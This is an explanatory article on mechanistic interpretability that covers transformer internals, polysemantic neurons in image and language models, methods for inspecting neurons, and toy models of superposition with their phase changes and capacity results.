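# Polysemantic neurons and induction heads: what bottom-up study of neural networks has found

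## Neurons, attention heads and the bottom-up method

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set during training. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but a large model has billions of weights, and nobody specified what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network's weights carry out. Much of this research is bottom-up. Researchers start with the smallest parts of a network, establish what each part does, and try to explain the network's behaviour from there.

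Two of the best-known results from the bottom-up study of neural networks are polysemantic neurons and induction heads. Neurons are the single units of a network's hidden layers, and researchers call them polysemantic when they respond to several unrelated things, as many do. Induction heads are components of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, that continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

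### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. How a word is divided can depend on where it appears. For example, "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

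A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, and each layer then reads and adds to the running vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and one layer can influence another only through what it adds. If h is the stream entering a layer, the attention half of the layer produces h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP half then produces h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). After the last layer, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers added, and a final matrix turns that sum into scores for the next token. These equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring weights. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense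 to ask what one component contributed to it, even in a model with 96 layers, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron. An MLP layer treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of that longer vector, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

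A classic choice for σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector just after σ. Each neuron has a row of incoming weights, which act as a template matched against the stream. It also has a column of outgoing weights, which determine the vector it adds to the stream when it is active.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the last 25. The stream therefore has too few dimensions for each neuron to have its own.

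Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel. Each head scores the current position and all earlier ones, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. The head also multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, which determines what information it copies, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position.

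An attention head uses separate weights to choose where to look and to determine what to copy. If xᵢ is the stream at the current position and xⱼ the stream at an earlier one, the attention score is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ and the vector that the head copies is W_O W_V xⱼ. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is called the QK (query-key) circuit, and W_O W_V is called the OV (output-value) circuit. The same paper describes a thought experiment in which a transformer with no MLP layers runs once to record where every head looks, then again with the attention weights frozen at the recorded values. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity lay in the choice of where to look.

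Attention heads can copy information other than the token itself. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model pick the right pronoun or verb form.

Current models differ from this plan in their details. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions the gated MLPs of Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3, in which a routing step sends each token to a few of many smaller MLPs. These variants change what happens inside a layer but keep the stream that layers read from and add to.

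### Features, privileged bases and circuits

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons fire for curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The feature here is a curve at a particular orientation, and a single neuron represents it. In other cases the network represents a feature by a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another.

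Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second includes only properties that humans understand, which would exclude, for instance, a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had found but chemists had not. The third defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used the third definition, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that a feature's activity should predict the presence of a concept, and that changing this activity should change the model's behaviour.

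Some of the trouble comes from the word "feature", which, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, researchers use both for an internal part of the model and for a property of the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the shifting usage to a real disagreement over the right level of analysis. The input sense suits polysemanticity better, because calling a neuron polysemantic relates one internal part to several properties of the input. The statement makes no sense if the neuron is itself the feature.

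Whether we should expect a single coordinate to mean anything depends on the layer. If the residual stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing, and there is little reason to expect coordinate 17, for example, to mean anything. In an MLP layer, the choice of axes affects the computation because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For two neurons with inputs (3, −1), ReLU gives (3, 0). Applying ReLU in axes turned 45 degrees anticlockwise and then converting back to the original axes gives (1, 1) instead. A coordinate system that the architecture singles out in this way is a privileged basis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with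 single neurons but does not force them to.

A circuit is a set of network parts and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a small car-detecting circuit in which a neuron in a middle layer takes input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. In transformers, researchers often draw circuits whose parts are attention heads or whole MLP layers instead of individual neurons.

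### Ablation, and what it measures

Researchers can work out from a circuit's weights what its parts could do. To find out whether the model depends on a part, they ablate it (remove its contribution) and measure what changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares its indirect methods to those of a neuroscientist, who may learn what a brain region does from patients with an injury there.

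Researchers can remove a component's contribution in several ways, including setting its output to zero and replacing it with its average, which is called mean ablation. Suppose a head's output along some direction is always close to 5 and varies by about 0.1 between texts. Setting the output to zero removes the variation, which carries the information, but also the constant 5, so later layers receive an input unlike any in training. If the model then fails, the unfamiliar input may be the only reason. Mean ablation removes only the variation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, preferred it for this reason, though they report that their findings hold under other methods too.

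An ablation study also needs a measure of performance. For induction heads, this is usually in-context learning, a model's ability to perform better by using its prompt, without any change to its weights. Unfortunately, the term is used for two different measurements.

The token-loss difference compares a model's predictions early and late in a text. It is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. The loss at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 10 per cent at the 50th position and 20 per cent at the 500th has a difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Olsson and colleagues, who used this measure, say they picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. By the 50th token, a text's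 language and type are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512 tokens their models could take in.

Few-shot accuracy is closer to what most people mean by in-context learning. The prompt gives a few solved examples of a task, followed by a new case. For instance, it might pair words with their opposites without stating the task. In Yin and Steinhardt's version, each prompt has ten example pairs and one query, whose correct answer does not appear in the prompt. The score is the share of queries the model gets right.

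Olsson and colleagues regarded the first measure as a broader view of the same ability, one that correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. But a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. A model that only reused names and phrases from earlier in a document would predict late tokens better than early ones, but it would fail at few-shot tasks such as giving opposites. Conversely, ordinary text seldom contains lists of solved puzzles, so a model could become much better at few-shot tasks with little effect on its average loss at the 500th token. An ablation that damages "in-context learning" on one measure may therefore barely affect the other, and a claim about what induction heads do for in-context learning is incomplete without the measure used. Yin and Steinhardt recommend separate names for this reason.

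### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The programme behind much of this vocabulary began with Olah and colleagues while they were working on image classifiers at OpenAI. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. They also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously, and that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks, a claim known as universality. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) still lists these three claims as the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

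Olah and colleagues describe all three claims as deliberately speculative, modeling them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of Schwann's claims, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His other claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of an idea even at the risk of being similarly wrong. By their own account, they had studied only a small part of a single vision model. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, recurred across several image classifiers. They thought that circuits research depended on the other two claims but could continue without universality, though it might then have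 to be limited to a few important models.

Olah and colleagues also compare their method to early microscopy. They note that microscopes saw little use for some fifty years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell, made them a scientific instrument. Critics who find the inspection of neurons too qualitative to count as science would have had the same complaint about Hooke. The comparison is a fair defence of looking closely before measuring, but it is not evidence that networks have a natural unit in the way that tissues have cells. Olah and colleagues base that claim on worked examples, such as the curve detectors, and on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. They also propose falsifiability as a standard for judging such work. Claims about small circuits meet it because someone who understands a circuit should be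 able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

Six years on, Barez and colleagues consider the field's core hypotheses still unproven. They distinguish a weaker version of universality, that similar algorithms recur across models, from a stronger one, that the internal representations themselves converge. The weaker version has decent support. There is less support for the stronger version, and recent studies have found the evidence for it fragile.

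### What is the right unit?

The first claim is about directions rather than single neurons, so a polysemantic neuron does not refute it. The essay gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. The features this neuron mixes may still exist, spread over several neurons. But polysemantic neurons make it harder to study a network one neuron at a time. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

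Even continuing a repeated phrase, one of the simplest things a language model does, takes more than one attention head. The induction head involved depends on a second head in an earlier layer, so a transformer with only one layer has no induction heads. Since neurons mix concepts and the simplest behaviours take several parts, it is an open question whether the right unit of explanation is a neuron, a direction, a head, a circuit or some larger structure.

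Top-down research starts from high-level concepts. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) takes patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons as its unit of analysis and looks in them for concepts such as honesty, setting aside the lower-level mechanism. A bottom-up researcher would hope to reach the same concepts eventually by studying the parts.

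## What inspection of trained neurons shows

To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start by running the network on a large collection of inputs and looking at the ten or twenty-five that activate the neuron most. If these are all photographs of dogs, the neuron is probably a dog detector. But the list covers only the top of the neuron's range. If a neuron's activation reaches 10 on dogs and 4 on tennis balls, and the collection has plenty of dogs, no tennis balls will appear on the list. The list also cannot separate things that tend to occur together, such as dogs and grass, or reveal a response to something the collection does not contain.

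Instead of searching for an input, researchers can construct one. For an image classifier, they start from random pixels, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjust all the pixels so as to raise it, and repeat. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as finding the image x that maximises

a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the neuron's activation and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Without the penalty the result is usually unrecognisable, because a vast number of images raise the activation and few of them look like anything. Olah and colleagues value this method as causal evidence, since everything in the finished picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. However, it doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary images, and one run gives only one picture. Earlier researchers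 had found that runs from different random starts usually ended in the same picture, so a neuron with two meanings might show only one of them, or an awkward blend.

Sampling inputs from the neuron's whole range of activations is slower but can catch weaker second meanings. When Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1, they checked the images that made the neurons fire moderately and found imperfect curves, or curves slightly off the preferred orientation. They also drew artificial curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and rotated real images until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour started. They still could not fully rule out that some other, rare stimulus also made the neurons fire.

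Probing is a way to find neurons that respond to a chosen concept. Researchers label a property in a set of inputs, such as whether a passage is in French, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the network's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited the classifier to at most k neurons, so that with k = 1 it used only the most informative one. Precision is the share of that neuron's firings that fall on French text, and recall is the share of French text on which it fires. A neuron that fires on 90 of 100 French passages and on 210 others has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3. These scores don't show whether the neuron responds to French and several unrelated things or detects something broader, such as any Romance language.

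A probe's result also depends on which inputs without the property researchers use for comparison. If they compare politicians' names with random words, the neuron that best separates the two may respond to people in general. If they compare politicians' names only with other people's names, it may respond to anything political, such as the names of parties. A probe finds only properties that someone thought to label, and its success shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

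### Image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single neurons deserved special attention. In a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, they compared the images that most activated a neuron with the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. Judging by eye, they found that the top images for a neuron had something in common, such as a rounded lower stroke, and that the top images for a random direction did too. They concluded that the meaning seemed to lie in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

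A later method, *Network Dissection*, scores a neuron by how well the image area that activates it overlaps with the area people have labelled with a concept. If neurons were no better than random directions, a random rotation of the axes should leave the scores about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotating AlexNet's axes lowered the scores significantly, and that for most concepts the best single neuron was a better match than the best direction in the rotated set. This would be expected in a privileged basis. It is also compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because finding a likeness among a handful of images is a much easier test than matching the outlines of a labelled concept.

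Single neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions and still respond to a mixture of things. Nguyen and colleagues looked for such mixtures in a close copy of AlexNet. They took the images that most activated a neuron, sorted them into clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre, and started the pixel-by-pixel search from that average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, starting from one cluster gave rows of produce, and starting from another gave a shop front seen from the car park. These are very different pictures of one concept, so the neuron isn't polysemantic in the usual sense. Olah and colleagues make the same distinction for a neuron that detects dog heads facing either left or right.

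Some neurons in the later hidden layers were harder to classify. One seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver, and its top 15 images also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might be the best description. But they could not tell whether the neuron mixed several concepts or their clusters were impure, and two further visualisation methods did not resolve the question.

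A common theme is much harder to find for InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it detects something cats and cars share, perhaps a rounded front with two bright spots, because the synthesised images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. These images were optimised to raise the neuron's activation, and whiskers or fur would not have raised it if the neuron responded only to a shared shape. The argument still relies on someone's reading of a picture, but no obvious theme like "underwater" unites these details.

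Olah and colleagues write that neural networks often contain polysemantic neurons, though they give no count. They still thought that the typical neuron could be understood or, if it could not, that some other direction in activation space could be.

### Language models

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the top-examples method to text. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons each, and they picked ten at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they searched every opening stretch of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then listed any pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25.

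The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the texts fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial, often a shared last word. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers were more often about subject matter, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes.

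Geva and colleagues presented these results as evidence that neurons are interpretable. In their account, each neuron is an entry in a memory. Its incoming weights detect a pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights raise the probability of tokens likely to follow that pattern. The figure of 3.6 does not necessarily measure polysemanticity, because the patterns may be related. A text could match several patterns at once. One neuron in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", which one annotator might list as one pattern and another as two. Only one person annotated each neuron, and no one annotated random directions for comparison.

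Even a neuron with a single clear pattern would explain little by itself in this model. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any of its neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 properties, including the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person. In the early layers, they found many neurons that each fired on many unrelated word sequences. One such neuron can't identify the phrase "social security" on its own, but a few together can if the other phrases that activate each one are mostly different.

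In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues stopped short of claiming that these neurons have only one meaning, which they thought existing methods could not show conclusively. How polysemantic a model looks therefore depends a good deal on which layers a researcher samples. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the trend was uneven. As models grew, some properties acquired their own neuron, some split into finer ones, and many stayed the same or varied without a clear pattern.

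Also in 2023, researchers at OpenAI tried to replace the human annotators with a language model. They gave GPT-4 texts marked with a neuron's activations and had it write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted from the explanation alone how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activations. They did this for all of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or about 1.7 per cent, captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation.

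This is a much stricter test than the one Geva and colleagues used, because a good explanation also has to predict where the neuron doesn't fire. But a low score does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron with one subtle meaning would also score low if GPT-4 missed that meaning or could not state it briefly, and a more capable model might explain more neurons.

### Top examples from more than one dataset

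In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's top examples from one dataset can look coherent and still give the wrong idea of the neuron. The final layer of BERT, a language model, produces a vector of 768 numbers for a sentence, and the researchers looked at which sentences scored highest on each number, or coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events introduced by a date, and those from novels were about people taking things from a pocket, coat or briefcase.

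To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top examples for single coordinates, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

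A random direction can look meaningful because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours, which tend to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the far end of the same direction holds different neighbours in each dataset. In these cases the pattern is real, but it comes from the neighbourhood rather than the direction. Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion, though it persisted without them. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 27 patterns in 30 sets and another finding 30 in 52.

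Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some of BERT's directions have a meaning that carries over between datasets, but they had to look at the whole range of activations to find it. They divided each coordinate's range into five bands and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. By chance, this should happen for 1.7 per cent of coordinate-word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30 per cent within a single dataset, and for 1.9 per cent in all four datasets at once, where chance would produce almost none.

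The comparison with random directions has limited bearing on MLP neurons, because Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the output of BERT's final layer, which corresponds to the residual stream. Little distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions there, so random directions should look about as interpretable as coordinates. The dependence on the dataset is more worrying, because it could affect any neuron that researchers interpret through the examples that activate it most. Geva and colleagues, for instance, took all their texts from a single collection of Wikipedia articles.

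### Shared words and shared neurons

Suppose a neuron fires on "the bank raised its rates" and on "the boat reached the bank". An annotator may record two unrelated concepts, finance and rivers, when the neuron responds only to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, set out to measure how much of the overlap between concepts comes from shared words. They compared neuron activations in pairs of sentences, varying separately whether the two target words were the same and whether their meanings were. If b is the overlap for unrelated words, w the extra overlap from a shared word and m the extra from a shared meaning, the four kinds of pair look like this:

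| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (finance) twice: b + w + m | "bank" (finance) and "bank" (river): b + w |
| **Different word** | two synonyms: b + m | two unrelated words: b |

They then divided the difference between the same-word and same-meaning pairs by the full range:

R = [(b + w) − (b + m)] / [(b + w + m) − b] = (w − m) / (w + m)

R is 0 if a shared word and a shared meaning increase the overlap equally, and 1 if only the word matters. The formula assumes the two effects add up, and Ait Hou and Hwa found little interaction between them.

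The study used sentences from a corpus in which people had tagged words with their dictionary senses. It covered 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and recorded the MLP activations at the target word in nine models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion). In all nine, activations overlapped more when two sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity (1 for activation patterns that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. R was 0.45, so the word contributed about 73 per cent of the combined effect, w/(w + m). In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87 per cent to about 65.

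Ait Hou and Hwa also looked, without regard to word sense, for GPT-2 neurons that fired reliably for one word and much less for others. About 67 per cent of these neurons responded almost equally to both senses of their word, and only 0.1 per cent distinguished them sharply. Mean ablation supports the distinction between neurons that track a word's sense and those that don't. Ablating the sense-tracking neurons lowered GPT-2's accuracy at telling the senses apart by 8 percentage points from 73 per cent, while ablating the others lowered it by less than one point.

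Ait Hou and Hwa estimate that about 57 per cent of the activating pairs share a word form in neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. This figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words, which they chose for their ambiguity. When they corrected a standard score for word form, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label, though they describe the correction as conservative.

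Much of the overlap also exists before the first layer, because both senses of "bank" start from the same embedding. In GPT-2, R rises slightly from 0.71 for the raw embeddings to 0.74 in the first layer, which Ait Hou and Hwa take as a sign that the network amplifies the effect. But R is lower than in the embeddings in every later layer, and in BERT it is lower from the first layer. The layers seem mostly to reduce an overlap that is already in the embeddings.

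Researchers have good reason to check whether the texts that activate a neuron most share a word before calling it polysemantic, because the neuron may be responding to that word. A shared word can't explain the neuron that responds to whiskers and car fronts, because that neuron is in an image classifier, which takes no text as input.

### Counting concepts and explaining mixtures

Researchers have found neurons that respond to mixtures of inputs in both image classifiers and language models, using more than one method. It is much harder to say how many concepts a given neuron represents. The turtle-and-diver neuron represents one if "something underwater" counts as a concept, and at least four if it does not. A neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" represents one if a word form counts as a concept. More data would not settle either case, because the answer depends on what researchers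 agree to call a feature.

Inspection also does not show why neurons respond to mixtures of features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition if the features' directions are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and two features, and that one feature raises the activation of both neurons while the other raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The layer has as many dimensions as features, and the two directions are at right angles, but the first neuron still responds to both features. Its top examples would look just like those of a neuron in a network with superposition.

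## Why neurons become polysemantic: toy models and theory

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, would explain polysemantic neurons because some neurons would have to respond to more than one feature. This explanation is hard to check in a trained language model because nobody knows how many features the model represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating data from features they had defined themselves. They trained small networks to pass the data through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. They could then see from the weights which features each network had kept and how it had arranged them.

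### Compressing and recovering features

An input to the toy model is a vector x of n numbers, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i. The model compresses x into a shorter vector h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To recover feature i, the model takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A negative bᵢ removes small amounts of noise, while a positive bᵢ lets the model output an average value for a feature it does not represent.

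Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ is the weight the loss gives to errors on feature i. It models the way some features help a real network with its task more than others do. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is absent from an input, in which case xᵢ is zero. Otherwise xᵢ takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity is plausible for real data, since most sentences are not in French and most photographs contain no dogs.

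When two features' directions are not at right angles, each feature shows up in the other's readout. This is called interference, and its size is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. Without the ReLU, the model is linear and interference of either sign adds to the error, so the model always keeps only the m most important features. The ReLU changes this because it turns negative interference into zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature.

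### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that the model has three features and two dimensions, with b = 0. It can place the features' directions at 120 degrees to one another:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The table shows how the model processes four inputs in which every active feature has strength 1.

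| Active features | h | Wᵀh | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because the ReLU sets the interference of −0.5 in the other two readouts to zero. This works at any strength. When two features are equally active, each reduces the other's readout by 0.5, so both come back at half strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty input.

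These failures matter little if they are rare. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.7 per cent of inputs, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. A model that represented two features perfectly and always output zero for the third would have an average squared error of 0.05, more than ten times as large. A model could also give one feature its own dimension and place the other two in opposite directions along the second dimension. Its average squared error would be 0.005, slightly more than the triangle's.

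Neither coordinate of h alone is enough to identify the active feature. The first coordinate is 1 for the first feature, but −0.5 for both the second and the third. The second coordinate separates those two, at 0.87 and −0.87. A researcher who recorded only the first coordinate would see the same response to two unrelated features, although the two coordinates together identify any single feature.

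*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to represent colours, with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) then produce the same two numbers. If no colour may contain more than two of the primaries, every pair of numbers corresponds to one colour. The information about two active features is therefore still present in h, even though the toy model's readout returns them at half strength. A more elaborate decoder, designed for at most two active features, would recover both exactly.

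### The phase change

Whether sharing a dimension reduces a model's error depends on how often features occur together and how much each one matters. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension, each fully on with probability p and otherwise off. If the model stores them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], it recovers either feature when only that one is on, but outputs zeros when both are on, so it makes errors with probability p². If it drops one feature instead, it makes an error whenever that feature is on, which happens with probability p.

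It is simple to add importance to this example. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the three obvious strategies have these average costs, shown for p = 0.2:

| Strategy | Cost | I = 0.1 | I = 1 | I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represent only the first feature | Ip | **0.02** | 0.2 | 2 |
| Represent only the second feature | p | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| Represent both, in opposite directions | (1 + I)p² | 0.044 | **0.08** | 0.44 |

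When the second feature has low importance, ignoring it gives the lowest loss. When the two features are equally important, it is best for them to share the dimension, and when the second is much more important, it is best to represent only the second. With p = 0.2, sharing gives the lowest loss when I is between 0.25 and 4. If the features are active only 1 per cent of the time, the range widens to between about 0.01 and 99. At the ends of the range, the loss curves cross and the best set of weights jumps from one arrangement to another.

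Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice turning into water. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which the features were active from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss. The resulting diagram had a region for each of the three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. They also calculated a diagram by comparing the losses of fixed strategies, and it had the same three kinds of region, also with sharp boundaries. Networks with three features and two dimensions gave similar results.

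Comparing a few fixed strategies can miss others. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath reported an exact calculation for a version without the bias b, which revealed a further region. When both features are important and usually active, the best weights can put them in nearly the same direction, even if the features are independent. In the example above, such a network would output the average of the two features for both. This output is exactly right when both features are on and off by half for each feature when only one is on. The network therefore tells the features apart poorly, but its error is low when they nearly always occur together. At p = 0.8 and equal importance, the expected error is 0.16, compared with 0.8 for dropping one feature.

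Larger toy models behaved much as the small ones suggested. One network had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When trained on dense features, it represented only the five most important, as a linear model would. As sparsity rose, the network represented more features by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to share dimensions first, usually as opposite pairs, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave qualitatively similar results.

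### Capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Scherlis and colleagues, treats a layer's dimensions as a budget that the network divides among its features. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it receives:

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, use its direction. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible total. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2.

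At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one partly represented feature to another would not lower the loss. Features share dimensions when returns diminish, meaning that the first half of a dimension given to a feature lowers the loss more than the second half does. If returns increase, the loss is lower when some features get whole dimensions and others get nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues calculated when each case holds for a simplified model with a quadratic loss. As Shi and colleagues explain, the answer depends on the features' kurtosis. For a feature centred on zero, this is its average fourth power divided by the square of its average second power. Giving a feature part of a dimension can be optimal when kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is active with probability p, and equally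 likely to be +1 or −1 when active, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which is above 3 when the feature is active less than a third of the time. This explains why sparsity encourages sharing, although the exact threshold is specific to this model and its loss.

Elhage and colleagues independently defined the same quantity, which they called feature dimensionality, and measured it in a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per feature plateaued at 1 and then at 1/2, where the features formed opposite pairs. The researchers had expected it to fall smoothly. Individual features also clustered at a few other fractions that matched regular shapes, including triangles at 2/3, tetrahedra at 3/4 (four features in three dimensions) and pentagons at 2/5.

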